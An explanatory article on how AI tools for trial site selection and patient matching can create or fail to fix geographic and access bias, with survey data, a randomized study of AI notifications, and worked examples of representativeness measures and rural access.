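# Geographic and access bias in AI-driven clinical trial recruitment and matching

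## How trials find sites and patients, and where AI comes in

A clinical trial tests a drug, device or other treatment on volunteers, following a written plan called the protocol. The sponsor, a company or institution, pays for the trial and is accountable to regulators for it. Investigators, usually physicians, enroll and treat participants at hospitals and clinics called sites. Finding participants is hard. The review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that slow recruitment ends 20% to 40% of oncology trials early. *Translating evidence into practice*, a 2026 paper on screening software, reports that only about 7% of adults with cancer join a treatment study.

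Drug companies and hospitals increasingly use AI software to choose where a trial will run and to work out which patients to consider for it. This software ranges from statistical models that forecast a hospital's enrollment to large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text, which can read a doctor's notes. It can find patients whom busy staff overlook, but it can also leave people out, especially those who live far from large hospitals or whose medical records contain little information. Which happens depends a good deal on the step where the software is used and on what happens at the other steps.

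### Picking the sites

Suppose a sponsor wants to test a new lung cancer drug. The trial protocol lists the eligibility criteria, which define who can and cannot join. The sponsor then picks the hospitals or hires a contract research organization (CRO), a company that runs trials for sponsors, to pick them. Someone also estimates each candidate site's feasibility, meaning whether it can enroll enough patients on time and within budget.

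According to Doga, Sahin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards quantum computing for clinical trial design and optimization*, most industry experts choose trial sites by their trial experience and success rate, their access to patients, and their investigators' known interest and commitment. A hospital that has never run a trial has little evidence of its experience or its investigators' commitment, however many lung cancer patients it treats. Thoelke and Knudsen, in *Closing the Rural-Urban Clinical Trial Divide*, also trace sponsors' preference for certain academic sites to relationships built with individual investigators over many years. (Thoelke works for Paradigm Health, which supplies AI tools for trials, so the two have an interest in this explanation, but it is a common one.) Sponsors still often choose poorly, and Doga and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 19% of opened sites never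 recruited a participant.

Sponsors have used software to search for trial sites. CTTI's *AI Workgroup Meeting 2 summary* (2025) describes how the drug company Merck searched its own version of ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, for terms such as gastric bypass, diabetes and gut peptides. Merck then ranked investigators using MEDLINE, a database of medical papers. The search found three ideal sites, one of them previously unknown to Merck. Software can therefore help a sponsor find new sites, though this search would have missed any clinic with no registered trial. Newer tools also rank sites by how many patients a model predicts each will enroll.

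It is hard to know how many sponsors use software this way. For its *2025 CenterWatch AI Benchmarking Report* (2025), WCG CenterWatch, part of a company that sells site-selection software, surveyed 444 people in September and October 2025. About 52% of sponsors had at least begun piloting AI somewhere in their trials, and 34% of those used it to identify sites or judge feasibility, or a little under one in five sponsors overall. pharmaphorum's *The AI imperative* reports a share of 67% among AI users, about twice as high. The gap probably reflects who answered and what they counted as use.

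AI use is also limited so far. *New Insights On the Impact of AI-Enabled Solutions* (Getz, 2025) reported on a mid-2024 survey of 79 sponsors and CROs by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, in which 11% had fully implemented AI in trial work and another 22% had done so partly. Two later surveys suggest more piloting than routine use. In Bain's *Clinical Trials Face Persistent Challenges and New Opportunities*, 65% of sponsors and CROs were piloting AI tools, but most used AI in under a quarter of their studies. Medidata's *How is AI Being Used in Clinical Trials?* (2026) found that a third of organizations used it in anything from a handful to a majority of trials, while the rest were still exploring or piloting it. Among planning tasks in the Tufts survey, companies most often used AI to identify diverse patient populations (52%), contrary to the more pessimistic expectations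 about these tools.

### Finding the patients

Once a site opens, its staff look for people to enroll, starting with prescreening, which means checking records for possible candidates before contacting them. A research coordinator can query the structured fields of an electronic record, such as age or a lab value, but symptoms and other illnesses are often in free-text notes that somebody has to read. Fierce Biotech reported a survey of 100 US site employees in which 27% of sites spent more than 20 hours a week reviewing patients. Sites often aren't paid for this work, according to *Pre-Screening Reimagined* (2025) from ACRP, a professional association for research staff. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (Morrison, Sushil and Young, 2025) cites a cost of $129 to $336 per enrolled patient for manual matching. Under these constraints, coordinators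 do not read every chart, and software might help by reviewing the rest.

Patient-trial matching software compares a patient's record with a trial's eligibility criteria. *Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trial-centric searches, which look through a hospital's patients for matches to one trial, from patient-centric searches, which look through a registry of trials for matches to one patient. Thoelke and Knudsen describe a commercial trial-centric system that continuously monitors health records for patients who are eligible or may soon become so. An LLM checks each record against the criteria, and staff confirm the result. They report that the system helped staff at Ochsner Health prescreen 41% more patients than the site had managed alone, though this is a vendor's figure from a single trial.

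The first automated systems ran fixed database queries and matched strings of text. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2010 study of five trials in which this crude method saved between 165 and 1,329 hours of review. By 2005 cancer patients could also look for trials through a web service, described in *An Internet-Based Cancer Clinical Trials Matching Resource*. IBM's Watson for Clinical Trial Matching followed in the 2010s, and Morrison and colleagues mention a 2016 pilot at the Mayo Clinic in which enrollment in breast cancer trials rose by 80%. But these earlier systems tended to work for one hospital or one set of protocols and fail elsewhere. Researchers then trained models to translate written criteria into database queries, and from about 2023 they began giving criteria and notes directly to LLMs such as GPT-4. The best-known of these LLM systems, TrialGPT, cut clinicians' screening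 time by 42.6% in a user study and has since been followed by a second version. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a 2026 review, calls recruitment the most mature use of AI at sites, but adds that nobody has yet shown that such gains carry over to routine work.

Sites have been slower than sponsors to adopt AI, but those that have adopted it often use it for recruitment. In the 2025 survey by WCG CenterWatch, 39% of sites were at least piloting AI, and 66% of those, or about a quarter of all sites, used it for recruitment and retention. Site Solutions Summit's *2026 Site Landscape Survey* (2026) found that half of adopters used AI for recruitment and that only 3.6% of sites had deployed a tool provided by a sponsor. Sites therefore mostly buy their own tools, but 34% of sites in the same survey had put off technology spending as their costs rose. If the sites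 with the least money are also the ones serving rural or poor patients, matching software will reach those patients last, however accurate it is.

Published accuracy figures for AI recruitment tools are good. In *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled studies published up to June 2024 and found that tools that screen patients directly flagged 91% of truly eligible patients (a sensitivity of 0.91). Tools that identify whole groups of potential patients had a sensitivity of 0.70. However, fewer than half of the 121 studies in the review applied their tool to an actual trial, and only 14% addressed bias.

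### From a flag to an enrolled patient

After software flags a patient's record, a clinician still has to raise the trial with the patient. *Oncologist-Reported Barriers and Facilitators to Offering Cancer Clinical Trials to Their Patients* found that trials were discussed in only 6 of 50 visits. Some of the patients had no suitable trial open to them, so the low figure does not reflect missed offers alone.

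*Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether better flagging increases enrollment. The study included 20,707 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston whose tumors had undergone genetic sequencing. AI models analyzed each new imaging report for signs that the cancer was growing and that the patient would soon change treatment, which is when a trial becomes relevant. For a random two-thirds of the patients, these signs triggered an email to the treating physician listing trials that fit the tumor's genetics. Physicians who answered the attached survey mostly agreed with the models' timing. Yet 2.20% of patients in the email group enrolled in a trial, compared with 2.03% in the control group, a difference well within chance.

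This result weakens the case that matching alone can fix recruitment, but it has limits. The models predicted only about half of the upcoming treatment changes. Enrollment was far below the planned level, which made a modest effect hard to detect. The physicians, most of them at a major academic center, may already have known which trials were open. Emails might be more useful to community oncologists who don't know of any open trials.

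However, in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Why AI-Based Clinical Trial Matching Has Yet to Solve the Problem* (2026), the oncologist Charles Jiang argues that matching gets a practice only about 20% of the way to enrolling a patient. The physician must then learn which biopsies and waiting periods the protocol requires and find out whom to call. In community practice this work is unpaid, because pay depends on the number of patients seen. Jiang's 20% is rhetorical rather than measured, but his explanation is plausible, and the extra work would be hardest on the places with the fewest research staff.

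SWOG's *TrialMatch* (2026) describes a tool of the same name aimed at this step. The tool went live in August 2026 on Mednet, an online community where oncologists put questions to experts. A doctor types in a case in plain language and gets back a list of trials enrolling in the area, which will be empty if there are none nearby. SWOG, a US cancer research network, is running a six-month study of whether the tool increases referrals. Roughly two-thirds of the oncologists on Mednet practice at community sites, so Mednet offers a better test of community use than Dana-Farber did.

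Finally, the patient decides whether to take part. Someone who says yes signs a consent form and then goes through formal screening, which not everyone passes. Of the 588 patients who consented during the Dana-Farber study, 444 enrolled. Software plays little part in consent so far. Yin and colleagues sorted their 121 studies into ten kinds of task, and obtaining consent was not among them.

### What counts as bias

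Bias here means a systematic difference between groups in the chance that an eligible patient enrolls. The groups might be rural and urban patients, or speakers of different languages. Differences due to luck do not count, and the comparison includes only people who could have joined the trial.

"Bias" can also mean prejudice in a model, as when software marks patients down because of their race or postal code, or it can mean statistical error. A matcher that misses one eligible patient in ten, at random and equally in every group, makes errors but isn't biased in the sense used here. Bias without error or prejudice is more troubling. Suppose a site-selection model correctly predicts, without prejudice against rural people, that a rural clinic will enroll three patients. If the sponsor opens the trial in a city instead because of that forecast, the clinic's eligible patients lose their chance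 to join.

The definition has two limitations. It takes the eligibility criteria as given, though the criteria can themselves exclude a group. One oncologist interviewed for *Oncologist-Reported Barriers and Facilitators to Offering Cancer Clinical Trials to Their Patients* said that strict laboratory requirements unintentionally exclude minority and underserved patients. The definition also counts gaps that arise because one group declines to take part more often, and while some of those refusals are free choices that need no remedy, others are due to the drive or the cost.

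### A chain of chances

The steps from protocol to enrollment can be written as a product:

**chance of enrollment = site within reach × record searchable × flagged if eligible × offered × consents**

Each term is the chance that an eligible patient passes one step, having passed all the earlier ones. The first is the chance that the patient can reach a suitable open site, the second is the chance that the patient's record holds the needed facts in a form software can search, and the third is the matcher's sensitivity. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

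| Step | Urban patient | Rural patient | Urban ÷ rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site within reach | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Record searchable | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Flagged if eligible | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Offered | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Consents | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Chance of enrollment** | **0.194** | **0.050** | **3.9** |

An eligible urban patient is 3.9 times as likely to enroll as an eligible rural one. If the matcher were repaired to flag 0.9 of eligible patients in both groups, the rural chance of enrolling would rise to 0.057, and the ratio would fall only to 3.4. The matcher would treat the two groups equally in this respect, but enrollment would still be very unequal. Opening enough sites to raise rural reach to 0.8, without changing the matcher, would cut the ratio to 1.4.

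By the same arithmetic, software can help a group and still widen the gap between it and another. Suppose that before the software, staff working by hand found 0.4 of eligible patients in both groups. The chance of enrolling was then 0.025 for rural patients and 0.086 for urban patients, an urban-to-rural ratio of 3.4. The software doubles rural enrollment but raises the ratio to 3.9. Using the same correct figures, one evaluator could call the software a success because rural enrollment rose, while another could call it biased because the gap widened.

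Real recruitment doesn't always follow a single chain. Some patients enroll because a doctor remembered a trial, without any flag. Distance can affect both whether a patient can reach a site and whether one who barely can agrees to keep making the trip. Still, some evidence suggests that the early steps matter as much as the example assumes. *Cancer Patients who Declined a Clinical Trial* cites a meta-analysis in which structural barriers, chiefly the lack of an available trial, and clinical barriers together accounted for more than 77% of patients who did not enroll. The clinical barriers were mostly ineligibility, which the chain leaves out, so the figure can't be applied directly to the example.

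Studies of real patients can measure only part of the chain. *Investigating potential disparities in clinical trial eligibility and enrollment*, by Patel, Shah and colleagues, tracked eligibility, documented offers and enrollment patient by patient at one US cancer center, and found that age and sex remained barriers to taking part. A study of this design includes only patients who have already reached the center, so it misses those who never got there, who account for most of the gap in the invented example.

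## What it means for a trial to be representative

A trial is representative only of a particular target population, the people to whom its results should apply, and only on stated characteristics such as age, sex or race. Patel, Shah and colleagues, for example, compared enrolled patients with other patients at the same cancer center. The same enrollment might look more or less representative if compared with everyone in the region who has cancer, or with the US population.

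Unbiased recruitment doesn't guarantee a representative trial. Severe kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, so a trial that excludes people who have it could treat every eligible patient alike and still enroll too few Black participants.

### Representative of whom?

Researchers usually compare trial participants with one of three populations. The national population is the easiest to look up, since a census counts everybody. People with the disease are usually closer to the target population, but counting them requires a disease registry or a health survey. A hospital may care more about the people in its catchment, the area its patients come from.

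The right comparison population depends partly on the product. A treatment is for people who have the disease, while a vaccine is mostly for people who don't have it yet. *Underrepresentation of ethnic minorities in UK COVID-19 trials* objects to a review that compared both kinds of trial with the UK census. COVID-19 disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, so a treatment trial that matched the census would still have enrolled too few minority patients.

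The Adaptive COVID-19 Treatment Trial (ACTT), which tested drugs on hospital patients in four stages during 2020 and 2021, has been judged both representative and unrepresentative. In 2020, the pharmacist Daniel Chastain and colleagues criticized its first stage for a lack of diversity. The University of Georgia's *COVID-19 clinical trials lack diversity* reports that 20% of participants were Black, which is well above the Black share of the US population, but the critics were comparing participants with COVID-19 cases. In Alabama, Black people made up 27% of the population but 43% of cases, according to Fierce Biotech's *Researchers call out Gilead over diversity of remdesivir trials*.

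Ortega-Villa, Hynes and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Demographic Representation in Clinical Trials*, later compared ACTT's 3,509 US participants with three datasets. The trial had larger shares of Black participants, Hispanic participants and people aged 65 or over than both the census and all reported COVID-19 cases. Compared with patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in areas around some of the trial's sites, its Black share was about equal, its Hispanic share was equal or higher, and its share aged 65 or over was too low in three of the four stages. Whether older people were overrepresented or underrepresented therefore depended on the dataset, while women were underrepresented in all three comparisons.

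Ortega-Villa and colleagues prefer the comparison with hospitalized patients. Several of them helped run ACTT, and this comparison supports their view that the trial did well on race, but they have a good reason to prefer it, since only hospitalized patients could join. In the data on all cases, so many reports left race blank that ACTT had higher shares of both Black and White participants than the case data did.

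To put a number on such comparisons, researchers often use the participation-to-prevalence ratio (PPR):

**PPR = group's share of trial participants ÷ group's share of people with the disease**

A participation-to-prevalence ratio (PPR) of 1 means that a group's share of trial participants equals its share of people with the disease. By convention, a PPR from 0.8 to 1.2 counts as representative. The denominator can instead be the group's share of the census or catchment population, though the result is then not strictly a PPR.

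*Adequate Catchment Area Representation in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Lee, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2025) reports that of 2,317 participants in cancer treatment trials at the University of California, Irvine, between 2015 and 2023, 20.5% were Hispanic and 2.4% were Black. The worked example in the table combines these trials as if they were one. The table's figures for US cancer patients come from registry data in *Measuring representation in clinical trials* (Friedson, Humphreys and Cha, 2026).

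| Comparison population | Hispanic share | Ratio | Black share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US population | 19.1% | 1.07 | 13.6% | 0.18 |
| US cancer patients | 8.75% | 2.34 | 11.11% | 0.22 |
| Orange County residents (the catchment) | 34.0% | 0.60 | 2.3% | 1.04 |

By these numbers, Hispanic patients are well represented, overrepresented or underrepresented, depending on the comparison. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the gap with the county but still call Hispanic enrollment robust, citing the national figure. For Black patients, they cite the county figure. Each time, they favor whichever of their two comparisons makes enrollment look better. A better comparison would be with Orange County residents *with cancer*. The Hispanic share of that group is probably well below 34%, because cancer is mostly a disease of older people and Hispanic Americans are younger on average.

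A health system can also compare trial participants with its own patients, as *A novel approach to assessing disparity in representativeness of clinical trial participants* (2024) did for 4,537 participants in the Midwest. This is a sensible way to check whether staff or software overlook patients already in the system's records. But, like the study by Patel and colleagues, it leaves out anyone who never became a patient there.

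Comparing a trial's participants with everyone who has the disease can be misleading, because many new cancer drugs treat only tumors with a particular mutation or marker. For example, Black patients' share of triple-negative breast cancer is 4.4 percentage points higher than their share of breast cancer overall. Friedson and colleagues compared the makeup of several hundred US cancer trials with registry figures, then shifted the figures and repeated the comparison. A five-point shift reversed the finding on whether a trial was representative for 24% of trials on sex, 32% on race and 40% on ethnicity. Five points is a lot for a group that makes up a tenth of patients, so this is a harsh test for race and ethnicity. Still, the gap is nearly that large for triple-negative breast cancer, and it is 10.7 points for one form of advanced prostate cancer.

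### Enrollment as a classifier

*Quantifying representativeness in randomized clinical trials using machine learning fairness metrics* (Qi, Cahan and colleagues, 2021) takes its approach from research on biased algorithms. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into two categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse, and fairness researchers check whether it approves one group of people less often than another. The paper treats enrollment as if a classifier had sorted everyone with the disease into "enrolled" and "not enrolled". In its ideal trial the sorting is random, so belonging to a group doesn't affect a person's chance of being enrolled.

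The obvious measure is the ratio of one group's chance of enrolling to everyone else's. This resembles the urban-to-rural ratio in the worked example of recruitment, except that it covers everyone with the disease and not just eligible patients. Calculating each chance directly would require a count of all those people. Qi and colleagues show that the shares are enough:

**chance if in group ÷ chance if not in group = odds of group in trial ÷ odds of group in target population**

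A group's odds are its share divided by everyone else's share. Dividing its odds in the trial by its odds in the target population gives the ratio of its chance of enrolling to everyone else's. This works because a group's chance of enrolling equals its share of the trial, divided by its share of the target population, times the overall chance of enrolling, which is the same for both groups and cancels out. Qi and colleagues call the natural logarithm of this ratio log disparity. It is zero for perfect representation and negative for underrepresentation.

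ACCORD was a large trial of treatments to prevent heart disease in people with type 2 diabetes. Women made up 38.6% of its participants but 44.5% of people with diabetes in a national health survey.

- Odds in the trial: 0.386 ÷ 0.614 = 0.629
- Odds in the target population: 0.445 ÷ 0.555 = 0.802
- Ratio: 0.629 ÷ 0.802 = 0.784
- Log disparity: ln(0.784) = −0.24

A woman with diabetes was about 78% as likely as a man with diabetes to be in the ACCORD trial. Qi and colleagues call a group underrepresented when this ratio is below 0.8 (a log disparity of −0.22), as it was for women in ACCORD, and highly underrepresented when it is below 0.6 (−0.51). The 0.8 threshold comes from a US rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring.

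The PPR for the same women is 0.386 ÷ 0.445, or 0.87, which counts as representative. The two measures disagree because the PPR compares women with *all* people who have diabetes, nearly half of whom are women, and this dilutes the gap. For a small group, the two measures give almost the same value. Neither measure is wrong, but anyone who chooses between them after seeing the data can often decide whether a group counts as representative. Ortega-Villa and colleagues recommend choosing the comparison dataset in advance whenever possible, and the same advice applies to the measure.

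Log disparity is useful because it puts groups of very different sizes on one scale, including groups that demographic reports often ignore. In SPRINT, a blood pressure trial, people who hadn't finished high school scored −2.32, meaning they were about a tenth as likely as everyone else to take part. Black participants, by contrast, were overrepresented in all three trials that Qi and colleagues examined. But the method treats any gap that isn't statistically significant as representative, so a trial can pass just because it is small. It also can't distinguish poor recruitment from deliberate exclusion. SPRINT, for example, had no participants with systolic blood pressure under 130 because its eligibility criteria ruled them out.

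### Who takes part

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the demographics of the trials behind each new drug it approves. *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs* compared these figures with the census. Among 55 pivotal trials (those on which approval mainly rests) for drugs approved in 2023, the share of Black participants was representative in only 23%, the share of Hispanic participants in 30%, and the share of Asian participants in 81%. *Diversity in Clinical Trials*, which covers drugs approved in 2024, compared enrollment with disease prevalence instead and found that most trials fell below a ratio of 0.8 for Black and Hispanic participants, so the shortage doesn't depend on using the census.

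Part of the explanation is that many of these trials recruit mainly outside the United States. FDA's *DTS 2025 Annual Report* lists 177 participants in trials of the hemophilia drug fitusiran. Of these, 7% were in the United States, 62% were Asian and 1% were Black. None were women, but hemophilia mostly affects men. Recruiting in more countries doesn't guarantee diversity either. In *Embedded transparency in artificial intelligence*, Blom and Pani cite a finding by Gross and colleagues that registration trials spread to more of the world over 25 years, but their participants did not become substantively more diverse.

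Publicly funded research appears more representative. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, reports that 14.0% of US participants in the clinical research it supported in fiscal 2025 were Black, about the same as the census share, and 12.6% were Hispanic, which is still below the census share. Of all participants, 57.8% were female (NIH, 2026). But "clinical research" includes studies that test no treatment, so these figures are weak evidence about who gets into drug trials.

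Some diseases have much larger gaps. *Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* cites a study of cancer drugs approved between 2008 and 2018. In the trials of those drugs, 3.1% of participants were Black and 6.1% were Hispanic. Dividing these shares by the registry shares in the table above gives ratios of about 0.28 and 0.70. For Alzheimer's drugs, Blom and Pani cite Franzen and colleagues, who found that the median trial was 94.7% White, with no significant improvement over nearly two decades. They also cite Guerra and colleagues on cancer trials, which disproportionately miss minority, elderly and rural patients.

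Women are better represented overall, and *Diversity in Clinical Trials* rated most 2024 approvals as good on representation by sex, but heart disease is an exception. The cardiology news site DAIC (2025) reports on a study of 1,079 cardiovascular trials registered from 2017 to 2023, in which women were 41% of participants. HealthDay's *Women still underrepresented in cardiovascular trials* gives PPRs from the same study of 0.66 for coronary heart disease, 0.74 for stroke and 0.79 for acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies).

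Most 2024 approvals also got a good rating on age, but that rating groups together everyone aged 65 or over. A trial can therefore include many people in their late 60s but provide very little information about the patients most likely to be frail. Becker's Hospital Review's *New drug trials underrepresented older adults, FDA study finds* describes a more detailed analysis of 166 trials for drugs submitted between 2010 and 2019. People aged 75 and over were underrepresented in trials for type 2 diabetes and the most common kind of lung cancer. In trials for heart failure, osteoporosis, insomnia and stroke prevention, people over 80 were underrepresented.

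### Does it matter?

Sanyi, Byiringiro and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Representativeness in Clinical Trials*, give three reasons for wanting representative trials: the validity of the results beyond the trial, fair access to research, and public trust. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A treatment's effects can differ between groups.
2. Trials that include those groups can reveal the difference.
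3. Shared participation builds trust in medicine.
4. Taking part is itself a benefit, which groups should share fairly.

The claims about trust and benefit could hold even if every drug worked identically in everyone.

Some drugs work less well in some populations than in others. Friedson and colleagues give two examples from heart medicine. The anti-clotting drug clopidogrel works less well in people with certain variants of the CYP2C19 gene, which are more common among people of African and East Asian ancestry. ACE inhibitors, a common blood pressure treatment, work less well in Black populations. Doctors learned of these differences only after the drugs were in use.

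Representation matters even when a drug's effect depends on a gene for which race is a poor stand-in, as with clopidogrel. A gene test would serve a patient better than a racial average, but somebody has to notice that a drug is failing some people before anyone knows which gene to test for. That is harder if few of those people are in the trial. Groups also differ in ways that no gene test would pick up, such as their other illnesses or whether they can get to a clinic to have a dose adjusted.

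Some epidemiologists reject the idea that a good study needs a representative sample. Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) argued against it in *Why representativeness should be avoided*, and Richiardi, Pizzi and Pearce (2013) took the milder view that a representative sample is usually unnecessary. For example, a study of British doctors helped to establish that smoking kills, although doctors are not typical of the public. This debate was largely about studies that observe people over time, but the argument is even stronger for randomized trials. Randomization makes the treated and untreated participants alike on average, so the comparison between them is fair, or internally valid, whoever they are.

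Internal validity guarantees an unbiased answer only for the people in the trial. Suppose a drug prevents 10 heart attacks per 100 patients under 70 but only 2 per 100 older patients, and half of all patients are 70 or over. The true average is 6 per 100, but an internally valid trial in which 90% of participants were under 70 would find 9.2. Nohr (2013) made a similar point in reply to Rothman and colleagues, arguing that how much a cause matters in a population depends on which other causes are present there. Statisticians can reweight a trial's results to match the target population, which would give 6 in this example, but they need enough older participants and have to know that the drug's effect depends on age.

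A representative trial may well not detect a difference in a drug's effect between two groups. Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher (2014) argue that representativeness doesn't help with this, and the arithmetic largely supports them. Take a trial just big enough to detect a drug's overall effect. To detect an equally large difference in effect between two groups, it would have to be about 1 ÷ (*p* × (1 − *p*)) times as big, where *p* is the smaller group's share of participants (assuming that outcomes vary equally in both groups). If Black participants make up 13.7% of the trial, which is their share of the US population, it must be about 8.5 times as big. If the two groups are equal in size, 4 times is enough. If the difference is only half as large as the overall effect, both figures quadruple. So a sponsor who wants to know whether a drug works differently in Black patients should enroll far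 more of them than a representative trial would.

This is a good argument for overrepresenting some groups, but it doesn't justify current practice. At the 3.1% share in the older cancer trials, the trial would have to be about 33 times as big. Researchers can also pool small subgroups from many trials, but only if each trial enrolled some members of the group.

The claim that diverse enrollment builds trust is harder to assess. *Examining equity-related eligibility criteria in clinical trials supporting 2022 US drug approvals* gives it as a reason for diverse enrollment, and it is plausible, but trust may instead lead to more diverse enrollment. Lee and colleagues cite mistrust as a reason why Black patients enroll less often, and trace it partly to the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Sanyi and colleagues themselves describe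 representative participation as a surrogate for inclusion, useful because it can be counted. Few patients ever see a trial's demographic table, so if trust is the goal, how a trial treats people probably matters more than its final percentages. ACTT, for example, hired staff to recruit patients who didn't speak English and translated its consent form into nine languages.

*Preserving and Promoting Clinical Trial Representativeness* (Di Muro, Dangas and colleagues, 2025) lists reduced access to new therapies among the harms of underrepresentation. But a participant may get a placebo, or a drug that turns out to be worse than the usual care. Doctors randomize patients because they don't yet know whether the new drug is better, so a group that stays out of a trial has sometimes avoided a worse treatment.

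The best reply is that people lose the option of joining. For someone whose cancer no longer responds to standard drugs, an untested drug may well be worth the risk, and the patient should make that decision. On this view, the important question is whether an eligible patient could have joined, which demographic percentages don't measure. The Diversity Action Plans that a 2022 US law will require for some trials cover age, sex, race and ethnicity. A trial could match US cancer patients exactly on all four and still draw every participant from a handful of big cities.

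## Distance, rurality and who can reach a trial

To study whether trials leave out rural patients, researchers have to define "rural" and separately measure who can reach a trial, because a rural patient can live half an hour from a major cancer center and a city resident may have no way to get to one. Depending on the measure, either most of the United States has no cancer trials or nearly everyone lives within an hour of one.

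### Two official meanings of rural

The rural-urban continuum codes, one of two sets of US Department of Agriculture (USDA) codes that health researchers often use, give each county a number from 1 to 9. According to PolicyMap's *United States Department of Agriculture, Economic Research Service (ERS/USDA) Rural-Urban Continuum Codes*, they grade metropolitan counties by the population of their metropolitan area, and all other counties by how urbanized they are and whether they border a metropolitan area. Researchers usually treat codes 1 to 3 as urban and 4 to 9 as rural.

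The rural-urban commuting area (RUCA) codes apply to census tracts, which typically hold a few thousand people. The USDA Economic Research Service assigns a tract to an urban core if at least half of its residents live in a single urban area. It codes other tracts by the destination and size of their largest commuting flow. Code 1 is for tracts in the core of a metropolitan area, and code 10 is for tracts whose largest commuting flow doesn't go to an urban area.

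Suppose a town of 2,000 people lies at the far end of a large county whose main city has 200,000. Nearly everyone works in the town or on the surrounding farms. The continuum codes classify the town as urban because its county is metropolitan, but its tract has commuting code 10, which is rural. A study that relies on county codes would count the town's patients as urban, however long their drive. The opposite can happen to a town just across the county line, in a county with no city of its own. If 40% of its workers commute to the city, the commuting codes classify it as metropolitan and the continuum codes classify it as rural.

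Whether a tract counts as rural also depends on how the commuting codes are grouped. USDA Economic Research Service's *RUCA 2020 Rural Urban Classification Examples* gives alternative groupings that differ on tracts with weak commuting links. For example, a tract that sends 20% of its workers to a metropolitan core is metropolitan in one grouping and rural in another.

### Measuring reach

Drive time is closer to what patients care about. *Geospatial Access to CAR-T Clinical Trials for Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma*, on trials that treat cancer with a patient's own re-engineered immune cells, shows how researchers calculate it. They built a road network with driving speeds, took the central point of every ZIP code area in the country, and found the quickest route from each point to a site that was enrolling. They then weighted each area by its adult population. With a cutoff of, say, 60 minutes, access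 is a simple share:

**access = people in areas within 60 minutes of a site ÷ all people**

This travel-time calculation assumes normal traffic. It also assumes that everybody has a car and lives at the center of their ZIP code area, which can be far from true in the rural West. *Assessing populations with access to National Cancer Institute-funded sites* (Shriver, Sahar and colleagues, 2025) used road distance instead, because travel time varies with the weather, the hour and the means of transport. But distance doesn't account for the type of road, and driving 40 miles on an interstate is very different from driving 40 miles on a mountain road.

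Many studies also use the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Social Vulnerability Index. *Association of Neighborhood Social Vulnerability With Metastatic Cancer at Diagnosis* describes it as a ranking built from 16 census variables on socioeconomic status, household characteristics, racial and ethnic minority status, and housing and transportation. A county at the 90th percentile is more vulnerable than 90% of counties. The index doesn't measure distance, so a poor urban county with several large hospitals can rank very high. Because it combines poverty, race and transport in one number, it also can't show which of them accounts for a shortage of trials.

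### Which counties have trials

Sekar, Herrel and Stensland (2024), in *Social Determinants of Health and the Availability of Cancer Clinical Trials*, looked for phase 2 and phase 3 trials of eight common cancers in 3,142 US counties between 2007 and 2022. They divided the counties into five groups by vulnerability and adjusted for population, cancer incidence and the presence of an accredited cancer hospital. After adjustment, 49.6% of the most vulnerable counties had at least one trial, compared with 70.0% of the least vulnerable, so a lack of accredited hospitals can't explain the whole difference. The most vulnerable counties also had fewer trials per 100,000 residents aged 50 or over (223, compared with 579), and this gap grew over the period.

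That study counts a county as having a trial even if its only trial ran from 2008 to 2010 and can't enroll a patient today. *State of geographic access to cancer treatment trials in the United States* (Kirkwood, Schenkel and colleagues, 2025) counted only the 6,710 treatment trials open in 2022. It found none in 70% of counties (86% of nonmetropolitan counties and 44% of metropolitan ones). From 2017 to 2022, the number of trials per person rose by 4% a year, while sites per person fell by 3% a year.

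*Vulnerability index impacts distribution of prostate cancer clinical trials* (Abreu de Goes, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), the newest county study, covers 884 trials. Its counts imply that 41% of urban counties had at least one prostate cancer trial over six years, compared with only 7% of rural counties. Neither the incidence of prostate cancer nor its death rate predicted where the trials were.

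| Study | Trials counted | Counties with none |
|---|---|---|
| Sekar and colleagues | Phase 2 and 3, eight common cancers, 2007–2022 | 42% |
| Kirkwood and colleagues | Phase 1 to 3 treatment trials, all cancers, open in 2022 | 70% |
| Abreu de Goes and colleagues | Prostate cancer, 2019–2025 | 80% |

The three figures are compatible because fewer counties qualify when the period is shorter or the disease is defined more narrowly. Even 80% is probably an underestimate for a patient with a particular cancer who needs a trial now.

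The prostate study also found that, among counties with trials, the least vulnerable had about twice as many per household as the most vulnerable. The least vulnerable counties also appeared to have 3.7 times the odds of having no trials, but this doesn't show that well-off counties go without trials more often. The statistical model probably explains much of the discrepancy. It splits the counties without trials into those expected from a low average and an extra group beyond that, and the 3.7 applies only to the extra group. Vulnerable counties have a lower average, so they account for more of the expected zeros. Drug companies sponsored 62% of the trials in the most vulnerable counties but only 31% in the least vulnerable, where universities were the main sponsors. At least for prostate cancer, academic sponsors seem to run trials closer to their own institutions.

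### How far patients live from trials

A county without a trial may border one with hundreds. HMP Global Learning Network's *Many Older Americans Lack Local Access to Cancer Clinical Trials, Study Finds* reports Kirkwood and colleagues' finding that counties without trials are home to 19% of Americans aged 55 or over, but only 6% of that age group live more than an hour's drive from the nearest site. So at least two-thirds of the older people in counties without trials can reach a site within an hour. The 70% figure, which people often quote as a measure of access, mostly reflects the large number of thinly populated counties.

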